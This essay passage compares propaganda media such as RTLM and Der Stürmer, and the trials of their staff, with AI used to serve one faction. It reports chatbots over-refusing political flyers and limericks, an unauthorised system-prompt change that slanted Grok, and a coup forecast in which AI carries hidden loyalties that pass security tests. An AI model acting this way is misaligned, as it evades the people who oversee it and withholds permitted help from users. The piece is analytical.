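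In its bolder form, the argument from precedent is that an obedient medium is more dangerous than a disobedient one. Radio Rwanda is the closest thing to a test. It shared some staff and equipment with RTLM, but until April 1994 it stayed far milder under less compliant managers. Hardliners first bypassed the station, then took it over once its director had fled and some of its journalists were dead. Nobody has measured how many lives its initial restraint saved, if any.

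There is good evidence that RTLM's staff did what their managers wanted. In late June or early July 1994, after a French diplomat complained, Nahimana arranged for the station to stop attacking the UN peacekeepers on air, and the attacks stopped. Announcers had also appealed for an end to the killing on one day in mid-May, which suggests that somebody could tell them what to say.

Georges Ruggiu, the station's Belgian announcer, admitted that the manager, Phocas Habimana, had expressly instructed him to use the phrase "go to work". Management also reprimanded him for not fully reflecting the station's policy. But Ruggiu gave this account as part of a plea agreement, when it was in his interest to look like a subordinate, and judges in a later trial did not find him credible. Nahimana's intervention is better evidence, because it changed what the station broadcast.

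### Streicher and Fritzsche at Nuremberg

After the war, the Allies tried leading Nazis before an international tribunal at Nuremberg. The judges had to decide whether words could make someone guilty of crimes that other people had committed. They convicted Streicher of crimes against humanity and sentenced him to death, but acquitted Fritzsche.

The judges who convicted Streicher wrote that he "infected the German mind with the virus of anti-Semitism" and noted that his paper, *Der Stürmer*, had reached a circulation of 600,000 in 1935 (text published by the history website PHDN). They relied on what Streicher had written and when. In January 1943 he praised Hitler for freeing the world of Jews. The judges could not measure how far the paper had changed its readers' minds, and they did not name a killer who had acted because of it. They held that incitement to murder and extermination, at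 a time when Germans were killing Jews in the East, was a form of persecution (TracesOfWar, *Verdict Julius Streicher*).

Fritzsche had claimed in broadcasts that Jews had caused the war and that their fate had turned out as unpleasant as Hitler had predicted. According to the verdict on TracesOfWar, the judges found that his position was not important enough to infer that he had helped devise propaganda campaigns, and that his speeches had not urged the persecution or extermination of Jews. They acquitted him, with the Soviet judge dissenting. Time reported that a German denazification court then sentenced him to nine years' hard labour for political crimes against the German people.

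The judges acquitted Fritzsche both because he repeated what his superiors had decided and because of the content of his speeches. The verdict therefore does not show that they would have acquitted a junior announcer who had read out calls for murder. Senior officials could also be held responsible for propaganda that others delivered. In 1949 an American court at Nuremberg convicted Otto Dietrich, the Reich press chief, partly for the anti-Jewish instructions that his office had sent to newspapers.

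None of these men was charged with inciting genocide, because international law did not yet recognize that crime. The legal scholar Gregory Gordon argues that their cases laid the groundwork for it.

### Incitement without proof of a killing

The Genocide Convention treats direct and public incitement as a crime separate from genocide itself. Nobody applied the provision for more than forty years after 1948, until the UN Security Council created the International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda (ICTR) in 1994. ICTR's *Prosecutor v. Serugendo* (2006) lists four elements:

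- The accused incited others to commit genocide.
- The incitement was direct.
- The incitement was public.
- The accused personally intended to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part.

A radio broadcast is plainly public. Whether it is direct depends on what the audience understands, so coded language can still be direct. Ruggiu admitted that "go to work" had come to mean killing Tutsis and Hutu opponents of the government, and that *inyenzi*, the station's nickname for the rebels, had come to mean people to be killed.

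A prosecutor can prove all four elements without showing that anyone died, obeyed the speaker or was even persuaded. ICTR's *Prosecutor v. Ruggiu* (2000) explains that genocide is so serious that the law must punish direct and public incitement to it even when the incitement fails. Lawyers call this an inchoate crime, one that is complete before the harm it aims at has happened, so in principle the authorities can arrest the speaker before the killing starts.

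The rule also avoids a problem of proof. Yanagizawa-Drott estimates that RTLM drew about 51,000 people into the violence, but even if that figure is exactly right, nobody can show that a particular killer would have stayed at home without the radio.

One of Ruggiu's broadcasts shows how hard it can be to tell whether words on air caused deaths, even when the facts look clear. Between 8 and 13 April 1994 he warned people in Gikondo, a district of Kigali, about rebel infiltrators. The station's editor-in-chief, who lived there, later told him that many people had died as a result, including women and children. But militias were already killing people across the city, so some of the victims might have died anyway. The prosecution did not have to show that Ruggiu's words contributed substantially to the murders to prove incitement, but it would have had to show this to convict him of instigating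 them, which is a different charge.

The crime does not require that any harm result, so only directness and intent separate it from hateful speech that falls short of a call to kill. Those two requirements matter a good deal to people who worry that governments will use such laws against their critics.

### The Media Trial and its appeal

In December 2003 the ICTR convicted Nahimana, Jean-Bosco Barayagwiza and Hassan Ngeze in what became known as the Media Trial. Barayagwiza was another founder of RTLM and led an extremist party, the Coalition for the Defence of the Republic. Ngeze edited the extremist newspaper *Kangura*. The International Crimes Database's *Ferdinand Nahimana, Jean-Bosco Barayagwiza, Hassan Ngeze v. The Prosecutor* records that the judges found all three guilty of genocide, conspiracy to commit genocide, incitement, and extermination and persecution as crimes against humanity.

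The judges treated the station, the newspaper and the party as parts of one plan, which made it easier to hold the founders responsible for everything that followed. The Open Society Justice Initiative's *The Prosecutor v. Nahimana et al* argues that the judgment blurred the distinction between hate speech and international crimes. The organisation intervened in the appeal to argue this.

In November 2007 the Appeals Chamber threw out most of the guilty verdicts, including all those for conspiracy. Evidence that the three men had worked together was consistent with a plan to commit genocide but did not rule out other explanations. The judges also held that incitement is complete once the speaker has spoken, so they could not convict anyone of incitement for broadcasts made before the tribunal's jurisdiction began in 1994.

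On appeal, the tribunal still found a causal link between RTLM's programmes and the crimes of 1994, according to the news report *The Appeal Chamber Shows the Deficiencies and the Weaknesses* (2007). The Appeals Chamber confined Nahimana's guilt to broadcasts after 6 April 1994, and to his failure as a superior to stop or punish the staff who made them. To convict him, the judges had to find that he had effective control over the staff, that he knew or had reason to know what they were doing, and that he failed to take reasonable steps. His success in stopping the attacks on the peacekeepers helped prove his control.

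The judges did not hold Barayagwiza responsible for RTLM's broadcasts after 6 April, because the evidence did not show that he still controlled its staff. They also set aside his conviction as the superior of party members and militiamen who had incited genocide (ICTR's *Ferdinand Nahimana, Jean-Bosco Barayagwiza, Hassan Ngeze v. The Prosecutor*). Founding a station or leading a party was not enough to make him answerable for what everyone in it said. He remained guilty of other crimes committed through his party and its militia.

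The table gives the outcome for each of the seven main defendants discussed here, after any appeal.

| Defendant | Role | Outcome | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streicher | Newspaper publisher | Guilty of crimes against humanity | Death |
| Fritzsche | Commentator and ministry official | Acquitted at Nuremberg, guilty before a German court | Nine years |
| Ruggiu | RTLM announcer | Pleaded guilty to incitement and persecution | 12 years |
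| Serugendo | RTLM board member and technical adviser | Pleaded guilty to incitement and persecution | Six years |
| Nahimana | RTLM founder | Guilty of incitement and persecution, as a superior | 30 years |
| Barayagwiza | RTLM founder and party leader | Guilty of genocide, extermination and persecution | 32 years |
| Ngeze | Newspaper editor | Guilty of incitement, and of aiding genocide and extermination | 35 years |

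In these courts, the announcers' guilt did not make the killers less guilty. Rwanda's Gacaca courts tried hundreds of thousands of people for their own acts.

### Whether obedience can be a fault

Suppose a doctor gives a nurse a syringe of poison and tells her it is medicine. She injects the patient, who dies. The doctor is a murderer, but the nurse has done nothing wrong. Criminal lawyers call her an innocent agent, because the doctor used her much as he might use a tool. If a person can be blameless in this way, a transmitter certainly is. On this view, only the people who use an instrument are responsible for the harm it does. Blaming the instrument would distract from them, and might let the founders of a station like RTLM shift the blame onto its equipment or junior staff.

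The opposing view is that the nurse was innocent because she did not know. If she had known and given the injection anyway, she would have committed a crime by obeying. Under the rules of both the Nuremberg and Rwanda tribunals, superior orders did not excuse a crime but could reduce the sentence. So, on this view, anyone or anything that can understand a criminal order and refuse it should refuse.

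Ruggiu's case supports parts of both views. He had no say over the station's programmes and never fired a shot. The judges counted both facts in his favour and sentenced him to 12 years, although the prosecution had asked for 20. But after a tour of Kigali in mid-April he knew that the broadcasts were contributing to massacres, and he chose to stay at RTLM. He also hid Tutsi children under blankets in his jeep and drove them to safety, so he was able to act against the station's aims when he wanted to.

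Joseph Serugendo's role was more technical. He never made an inflammatory statement on the air. He maintained RTLM's equipment while serving as Radio Rwanda's head of maintenance. When rebel forces destroyed the station's transmitter in Kigali in early July 1994, he helped it return to the air from a makeshift studio on Mount Muhe. UN News' *Rwandan war crimes suspect sentenced to 6 years imprisonment by UN court* (2006) reports that he admitted giving the station technical help and moral support. His six-year sentence was short partly because he was terminally ill.

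Incitement to genocide requires the accused to share the aim of destroying a group, and both men admitted that they did, so neither conviction shows that obedience alone is a crime. Serugendo also sat on the national committee of the militia that did much of the killing. An engineer who did not want to destroy the group and kept the transmitter running only because it was his job would not have been guilty of incitement to genocide, although he might have been guilty of aiding other crimes.

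A duty to refuse also depends on what the person knows. The judges accepted that Ruggiu had arrived with a biased picture of Rwanda and lacked the knowledge to judge the situation for himself. People who rely on a faction for their information may sincerely believe that its victims are the aggressors. AI systems designed to refuse harmful requests would face the same problem.

Even well-informed people might not have received a criminal order to refuse until it was too late. In February 1933, German stations broadcast the election speeches of Hitler, whom the president had lawfully appointed chancellor. A rule against serving criminal aims would not clearly have kept those speeches off the air. A broader rule that let staff refuse to broadcast any politician they thought dangerous would have given unelected engineers and announcers a veto over elected governments.

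Refusal also achieves little when the faction can easily find someone else. RTLM needed only a handful of announcers, and if Ruggiu had refused to speak, the station would still have had the others. Refusal was more effective in March 1920, when right-wing troops seized Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. Printers and other workers went on strike, and senior officials would not follow his orders. Kapp could not replace thousands of people at once, and the coup collapsed within a week.

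## What is known about AI as an instrument of one side's persuasion

Kapp's coup failed because it lacked willing workers, and even RTLM needed a few announcers who could hold an audience. A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write pamphlets and argue with readers one at a time, so a faction that controlled one would need fewer people. The faction's gain would depend on how well LLMs persuade and how many people would pay attention to them. Researchers have measured persuasion carefully in experiments on paid volunteers, but there is much less evidence from real conflicts.

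### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an LLM instructed to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A control group had no such conversation.

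The researchers tested 19 LLMs on 707 issues, balanced between left and right, and chose which side each model had to argue. When told only to be as persuasive as possible, the models moved opinion by about 8.3 points compared with the control group. This is an average shift along a scale, not the share of people who changed sides, so it cannot be compared with the persuasion rates for Fox News or door-to-door canvassing.

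Talking with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversations' effect remained.

The experiments also compared ways of making a model more persuasive:

| Change | Extra effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power for the initial training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.5 |
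| Picking the most promising of at least 12 draft replies (freely available models) | 2.3 |
| Instructions to supply facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the person it was talking to | 0.4 |

The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would move someone's opinion. At each turn the LLM drafted several replies, and the system sent the one predicted to move opinion most. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1-8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A faction could therefore have a persuasive system without capturing a leading AI company.

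The more persuasive models were often less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues used an LLM to check 466,769 factual claims from the conversations, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. But when the newer GPT-4o was told to supply facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. In those conditions, nearly 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

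Models were more persuasive when they made more claims, true or false. The false claims don't seem to have persuaded people because they were false. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A propagandist would gain little by ordering such a system to lie, but would also have little reason to correct it.

### Debate champions and canvassers

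A second group, with some of the same members, compared AI with people who are good at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 Prolific participants and 18,978 conversations. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The AI systems came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

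The first three experiments used ten British policy questions. The human persuaders included the best performers from a tournament of 1,154 ordinary people. They also included 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them tried again after practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written in their place.

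| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament's best performers | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's advantage came largely from speed. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' approximate speed and reply length, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters.

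The share of a persuader's claims that were false also had almost no correlation with participants' sense that the persuader had lied. Audiences with no other source of information, like many Rwandan farmers in 1994, would presumably be no better at detecting lies.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked with either an AI or one of 18 canvassers, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised money for that charity for seven years. The AI increased donations by 21.3 pence per person relative to a control group, and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The AI's effect was clearly larger, but the ratio of more than three to one is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

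Most of these effects faded. In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. Among those who answered, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new gift four and a half months later. A propagandist would have to keep talking to people, as a radio station does, or reach them shortly before they were to act.

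### From paid conversations to conflicts

Giving away part of a small windfall is very different from joining a militia. Hackenburg and colleagues cite their earlier finding that AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour can be unrelated, and that conversations full of information do less to produce political action than to change opinions. So the chatbot that changes opinions most in a test might not be the one that gets the most people to protest.

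The experiments also tested only persuasion, while much of RTLM's influence seems to have come through coordination. A chatbot might be able to coordinate people too, but arguments between strangers about British policy provide little evidence of whether it could.

Getting people's attention may be harder than persuading them. Participants in both sets of experiments were paid, and in the 2026 study the policy conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues doubted in 2025 that many people would choose to have demanding political discussions with an AI. RTLM attracted listeners with music, jokes and news. Hundreds of millions of people already use chatbots every week for their own purposes, so a faction that controlled a popular one would start with an audience.

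AI conversations can also weaken extreme beliefs. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, and had an LLM respond to the specific evidence they gave for it. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Many people had thought that evidence could not change the minds of people who believe conspiracy theories.

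A 2026 preprint by Costello and others reports that LLMs can also talk people into conspiracy theories. Whether they strengthened or weakened these beliefs depended on their instructions, so AI persuasion does not necessarily favor truth over propaganda.

### Grok's instructions

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up a supposed genocide of white people in South Africa when users of the social network X asked about baseball, health insurance and the new pope. A group of computer scientists note in Talking Points Memo's *Grok’s ‘White Genocide’ Responses Show How Generative AI Can Be Weaponized* that the claims echoed views Musk had expressed in public.

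xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives along with each user's question. According to the statement quoted by IT-Online, the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and broke the company's rules. Neowin (2025) points out that xAI did not say who was responsible, only that the person had got round its review process. The company promised tighter controls and published its prompts. It had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident that February, as The Decoder (2025) reports.

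The slant in this case came from instructions, not from training or users. Other researchers got similar replies by adding a sentence or two to their questions, which supports that part of xAI's account. It is harder to establish who wanted the change. If xAI is right, Grok was used that day by an employee with access to the prompt, not by its owners. The computer scientists conclude that the techniques companies use to align a chatbot can also make it produce propaganda, which is close to the bolder form of the argument from precedent.

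Grok followed its new instructions so clumsily that users noticed within hours. An instruction to bring up the subject only when someone asked about South Africa would have been much harder to detect. The episode doesn't show how many readers believed what Grok wrote. The computer scientists suggest that such a system could nudge vulnerable people towards violence, and compare them with the about 3% of employees who click on fraudulent links in emails. The comparison is weak, since clicking on a link takes a moment's inattention, while most people need much stronger reasons to attack someone.

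### State media in the training data

A government that controls the press can influence a chatbot without giving it any instructions, because LLMs learn from text on the web and the government controls much of that text. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that commercial chatbots answered questions about China's leaders and institutions more favourably when asked in Chinese than when asked the same questions in English.

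To trace the probable cause, the researchers collected some 730,000 news articles that the Chinese government had scripted or selected, and looked for long matching passages in a public collection of web text used to train LLMs. About 1.6% of the Chinese-language documents in the collection matched, roughly 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions, the share was as high as 24%. Most of the matching documents came from sites other than known government or news sites, so removing official pages would have left most of them in the collection.

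Waight and colleagues then further trained a small, openly available model on different kinds of Chinese text. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, its answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news on the same subjects and ordinary Chinese web pages had weaker effects. This is good evidence that scripted news can cause a pro-government slant, although the researchers could not repeat the test on commercial models.

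A comparison of 37 countries, each home to most speakers of a language, showed a similar pattern, with chatbots describing the government more favourably in the local language where the press was less free. This result is only a correlation. The problem could be worst for small languages with little text from other sources. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, a 2026 study of 118 million state media articles, puts state media at up to 17.8% of the Uyghur web text available for training, the highest share it reports.

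The slant came from training and was apparently unplanned. Waight and her co-authors found no evidence that governments had set out to influence chatbots, though they expect governments to try. In this case, a faction that has captured the older media gains some influence over a new medium it does not own. By contrast, Duke George could stop Leipzig's printers from publishing Luther but could not affect what Wittenberg's printers printed.

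### What chatbots refuse to write

A chatbot can also help one side by refusing to help its critics. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) is by the Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions on Meta's platforms. In March 2026, the Board's researchers gave seven requests to ten LLMs from six companies, including Meta. One request was for a protest flyer and another was for a satirical limerick. The other five asked for opinions or for material about violence.

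The targets were leaders and institutions in five places that punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). The researchers repeated each request five times, in English and from Australia, and collected 13,524 responses. They used the underlying models rather than the public chatbots, and turned off the hosting companies' extra safety filters. Software labelled each response as a refusal or an answer, and its labels matched those of human reviewers 97% of the time.

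The models refused 34% of requests for flyers and limericks about the restrictive places, compared with 14% for the other places. Some of the models accounted for most of the difference. One version of Anthropic's Claude refused 59% of requests about the restrictive places and 16% of those about the others, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused 30% and none. xAI's Grok 4 Fast refused no requests, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused about a quarter in both groups.

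The Oversight Board could not determine whether this came from training data, the companies' efforts to make the models safe or deliberate restrictions. Some models cited local laws against insulting a king, but an LLM's explanation of its own behaviour is not reliable. Foreign state media are unlikely to be the whole reason, since the slant that Waight and her co-authors found was weaker in English. The law is not the whole reason either, since Taiwan protects political speech but had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten.

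When the models gave a clear answer, it was more likely to favour supporting the government of a freer place than that of a restrictive one. None of Llama 4 Maverick's answers favoured supporting any of the restrictive governments, and they usually cited human rights. But the models were also less likely to answer that there were good reasons to join a protest against those governments, often because of the danger to protesters. Someone worried about a user's safety might reasonably give the same answer.

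Fortune ran Tang's *Meta Oversight Board study* (2026), an Associated Press report on these findings, under a headline that said chatbots may be "the most perfect propaganda machine ever invented". The study itself does not support that claim, because it tested whether models would write criticism, not whether they spread a government's message or whether anyone believed it. A model that won't write a flyer is more like a printer who turns away a customer than like RTLM, and a user it refuses could go to Grok instead.

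### Propagandists as users

In December 2023, BBC journalists and Clemson University researchers exposed DCWeekly.org, a site that looked like an American news outlet but belonged to a propaganda network with ties to Russia. Its operators had begun using an LLM that year. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compares the site before and after the change.

A Russian propaganda site roughly doubled its output after it began using AI, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*, which describes a study of nearly 23,000 articles. In a survey experiment, readers found the articles produced with AI about as persuasive as the earlier ones. The site's operators chose the stories and the line to take, so the slant came from them. AI saved them labour, much as reprinting saved Luther's supporters the cost of transport.

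Doubling the number of articles does not necessarily double their influence. The operators might have expanded even without AI, and surveys that show people an article don't measure how many would have found it on their own. In an article by Hanks for The Debrief, Josh Goldstein, who studied AI-written propaganda in 2024, warned against assuming that a campaign works because it uses AI.

Evidence from the 2024 elections gives some support to that caution. Meta reported that AI content about elections, politics and social issues made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around that year's major votes. Meta had an interest in reporting a reassuring figure, and fact-checkers do not see everything. But the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in that year's elections and found no intention to deceive in half of them. They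 argued that demand limits political falsehoods more than supply does, because people who want such material can already find plenty.

Propagandists do not always need to deceive. *Generative Propaganda*, a separate study with a similar title, draws on interviews in India and Taiwan. Influencers and political consultants in India often tried to persuade people rather than fool them, so counting fakes would miss much of their work with AI. They often made their use of AI obvious, which reduced the legal and reputational risks.

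The 2024 elections may also be a poor guide to what came later. The AI content in them was mostly pictures, recordings and text for people to look at or read. Hackenburg and colleagues note that by 2026 political campaigns and covert influence operations were reportedly using AI for two-way text conversations with voters, the format that had worked best in the researchers' experiments.

### Wars, riots and an attempted assassination

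Supporters of armed groups have used AI too. Baele's chapter on extremism, *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, collects early cases. During the war in Gaza, people circulated fake pictures of Israeli soldiers in nappies after a Hamas spokesman claimed that the soldiers wore them. Islamic State's supporters used AI to transcribe and translate Arabic statements, and al-Qaeda's propagandists made fake news videos. During riots in Dublin, far-right groups shared AI pictures of muscular Irishmen protesting together. Baele nevertheless describes extremists' use of AI as "sporadic and disjointed".

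In most of these cases the slant came from users who already belonged to a side, but in one it came from training. In 2022 the programmer Yannic Kilcher trained an LLM on three years of posts from a far-right message board and had it post tens of thousands more there. The board's regular users took a long time to work out what was happening. The experiment showed that a machine could pass as a member of an extremist community, but the people it talked to had chosen to be there and largely agreed with it.

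The Dublin pictures were plainly artificial, so they probably misled few people about what was happening. The pictures alone are not enough to tell whether they encouraged rioters by suggesting that others were with them, which would be a coordination effect, or whether people who were already rioting simply enjoyed them.

The case most closely linked to a violent act did not involve a faction. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. According to Baele, his long conversations with Replika, a chatbot sold as a companion, helped strengthen his resolve. Its makers had designed Replika to go along with its users, not to promote violence, and the plan was Chail's. He might have gone ahead without the chatbot, but a friend willing to disagree with him would have been safer to talk to.

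Hackenburg and his co-authors measured opinions and donations, the Oversight Board counted refusals, and Wack and her co-authors studied a site's output and persuasiveness. None of them measured violence, so their results cannot provide an estimate for AI like the 51,000 participants attributed to RTLM. Such an estimate would be difficult even with good records of violence, because a change to a chatbot's instructions can reach all its users at once, as Grok's did. That leaves no unexposed group for comparison, like the villages where hills blocked RTLM's signal. Researchers might learn more from a chatbot that became available in one region before another, or from an outage that cut off some users during a conflict.

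## Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

Since nobody has measured AI's effect on violence, the argument from precedent depends on its fourth premise, that a faction-aligned AI would resemble a captured press or radio station in the respects that mattered. The relevant features are those that let a faction take control of a medium, ensured that it carried what the faction wanted, or led people into violence they would otherwise have avoided. Many other resemblances are irrelevant, such as the ability to reach large numbers of people, which RTLM and a chatbot share with a recorded weather forecast.

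### What writers have taken from the history of printing

In *Nexus* (2024), a history of information networks, Yuval Noah Harari draws some of the best-known warnings about AI from older media. He rejects what he calls the naive view of information, that more of it brings people closer to the truth and so makes them wiser. One of his examples is the European witch-hunts. Wink (2025), in *Information has no essential link to truth*, repeats Harari's point that *The Hammer of Witches* (*Malleus Maleficarum*) far outsold Copernicus's book on the motion of the planets. According to *AI futures* (2026), Harari uses the same example against the belief that more speech is the remedy for dangerous speech.

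No faction controlled the presses that printed the manual, so the witch-hunts illustrate the danger of false ideas in an open market, which is different from the danger of an AI aligned with one faction.

Harari also thinks that AI differs from every earlier invention because it can make decisions and create ideas. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a post for the bookseller Barnes & Noble, he observes that Gutenberg's press could copy the Bible but could not write a new commentary on it. In *Nexus* he describes two dangers: AI could intensify conflict between human powers, which he imagines divided by a "Silicon Curtain", or AI systems could come to rule all humans. Only the first danger resembles the case of RTLM. In the second, AI would no longer serve any faction, so the premise that the medium faithfully serves the side that controls it would be false.

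Former American secretary of state Henry Kissinger, former Google head Eric Schmidt and computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher made a different comparison in *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution* (The Wall Street Journal, 2023). They wrote that printing spread human thought quickly and widely, while AI distils and elaborates it. They feared a growing gap between what people know and what they understand. Their claim concerns knowledge rather than violence, but it is also relevant to propaganda. A reader of one of Luther's pamphlets could follow its argument from scripture and look up the verses, whereas the reasons a chatbot gives for an answer may not be what produced it.

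Other people cite printing to reassure. According to IHS, an American educational institute, its president Emily Chamlee-Wright compares AI with Gutenberg's press and regards early fears of the press as quaint. Harari quotes the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who counts printing among the technologies that have improved nearly every part of life and reduced violence. Harari also found an American magazine editorial from 1858, three years before the American Civil War began, which declared that the telegraph had made it impossible for old hostilities to continue.

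*Stop it! The printing press did not create the Enlightenment* (2023), a blog post, objects to the comparison and names Schmidt among those who misuse it. The Enlightenment began about two centuries after Gutenberg, and so much else had changed by then that printing alone cannot explain it. In Microsoft's *We are an information revolution species*, a historian at the University of Chicago argues that earlier information revolutions came in stages. Printers made bulky Bibles in the 1450s, pocket-sized books forty years later, and pamphlets for organised news networks twenty years after that. On this account, the absence of harm in a technology's first few years is weak evidence about its later effects.

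Work on the comparison with Nazi Germany has been less careful. Oguz's *Educating the Machine* compares Nazi indoctrination with AI in schools and armies, and also with Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. Fiction can illustrate a danger but isn't evidence for it, and a list of similarities doesn't show which of them caused the harm.

### An AI system as a whole radio station

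Harari contrasts AI with machines such as presses and radio sets. In a passage from *Nexus* quoted in Monday Morning Memo's *Facebook algorithms what they do*, he writes that Facebook's algorithms in Myanmar were more like newspaper editors than printing presses because they chose which posts to recommend, including the hate-filled posts of the monk Wirathu.

Kissane's *Meta in Myanmar, Part I* reports that the lead investigator of the United Nations mission said Facebook had played a "determining role" in the events that led to genocide. That is one investigator's judgement, but Harari's comparison with an editor doesn't depend on how large Facebook's effect was.

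If an AI system can do an editor's work, it should be compared with a whole radio station, including its announcers and editors, rather than with a transmitter. At RTLM, Nahimana and the managers decided what they wanted, and Ruggiu turned their wishes into broadcasts. An AI system would do Ruggiu's job. Ruggiu, unlike a transmitter, could have disobeyed, so the history of RTLM doesn't guarantee that an AI would be faithful. That would depend on how well its developers had aligned it.

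### Private conversation

RTLM broadcast the same words to everyone, whereas a chatbot can answer each person separately and address that person's doubts. Econlib's *Harari and the Danger of Artificial Intelligence* quotes Harari's warning that AI could form intimate relationships with people and use those relationships to change their opinions.

The persuasion experiments support only part of Harari's argument. Conversation with an AI changed opinions more than a written message did, but giving the AI information about the person hardly helped. The advantage probably came from answering objections as they arose. None of the experiments tested the months-long relationships that Harari describes.

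Private conversation may also be worse than radio at coordinating people. A man who heard RTLM call people to the roadblocks knew that his neighbours had probably heard it too, whereas someone who receives a message on his phone does not know what anyone else has received. The AI could send him the names of neighbours who had agreed to come, which would be more useful to a militia than a general appeal if he believed it. A faction could also keep its radio station for public announcements and use the AI for everything else.

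Outsiders would find incitement in private AI conversations much harder to detect than incitement by radio. In 1994 a human rights worker could find out whether RTLM was on the air by telephoning a listener in Rwanda, and prosecutors later used recordings of its programmes. If a million people had separate conversations with an AI, most of the evidence would be on the computers of whoever controlled it.

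### The appearance of neutrality

Rwandans knew which side RTLM was on, but a chatbot that has helped a farmer with a loan form and a sick goat may seem neutral when he asks it who attacked the next village. The slant that state media had introduced into commercial chatbots was also hard for ordinary users to notice, because the chatbots answered most other questions normally.

But people do not always want a neutral source during a conflict. RTLM's audience trusted it partly because it spoke for them, and an AI that openly took their side might earn as much trust. There is also little evidence that appearing neutral makes AI more persuasive. Participants in the 2026 experiments did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine, so the results cannot show whether people trust a machine more. A system can also lose its reputation quickly, as Grok did when it brought up South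 Africa in answers about baseball.

### Fewer people who can refuse

Anyone who wants to seize power today needs soldiers, officials and other people to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. *AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that once AI systems can do these jobs, a leader could replace these people with systems loyal only to him.

Davidson and his co-authors describe two other routes to a coup. The head of an AI project could build secret loyalties into military systems, which would pass security tests and turn on the government once the army had deployed them. Or a few officials could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use their advantage in weapons design, strategy, hacking and persuasion until they were strong enough to take over. These scenarios require AI more broadly capable than people, so the argument is a forecast.

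Replacing people who could refuse to take part with AI matters less for propaganda than for force. RTLM needed only a handful of announcers, but the violence required hundreds of thousands of people. Those people would have been just as free to refuse if an AI had replaced the announcer Ruggiu, but not if AI-controlled weapons had replaced the militias. The danger described in the coups argument is therefore greater than the one shown by the radio precedents, but the argument needs support from the history of armies and police forces rather than the history of media.

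AI could still change propaganda by making the takeover of a medium faster and harder to notice. Listeners could notice when familiar voices disappeared from German radio in 1933 and from Radio Rwanda in 1994. Someone with access to an AI system's instructions can change what it tells millions of people within minutes, without removing anyone whose absence they would notice.

AI could also help factions that are too small or poor to run a station. Baele identifies shortages of time, material resources and skilled staff as the main limits on extremist propaganda, and argues that AI offsets all three. In Rwanda, however, other private stations were off the air for reasons other than a lack of staff.

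A LessWrong commenter on *AI-enabled coups* pointed out a risk to the plotters. They would have to trust AI systems to seize power for them, and could not easily use other people to keep those systems under control. If the systems had aims of their own, the plotters would have made it easy for them to take over instead. Staff who can refuse orders therefore protect a leader from disobedient AI systems, even though they are also an obstacle to him.

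### Acting as well as speaking

RTLM could broadcast a number plate, but someone had to write it down first and someone else had to stop the car. An AI system connected to government records, phones and cameras could find the car, work out where it was going and alert the nearest roadblock. It would be doing work that officials and militiamen did in 1994.

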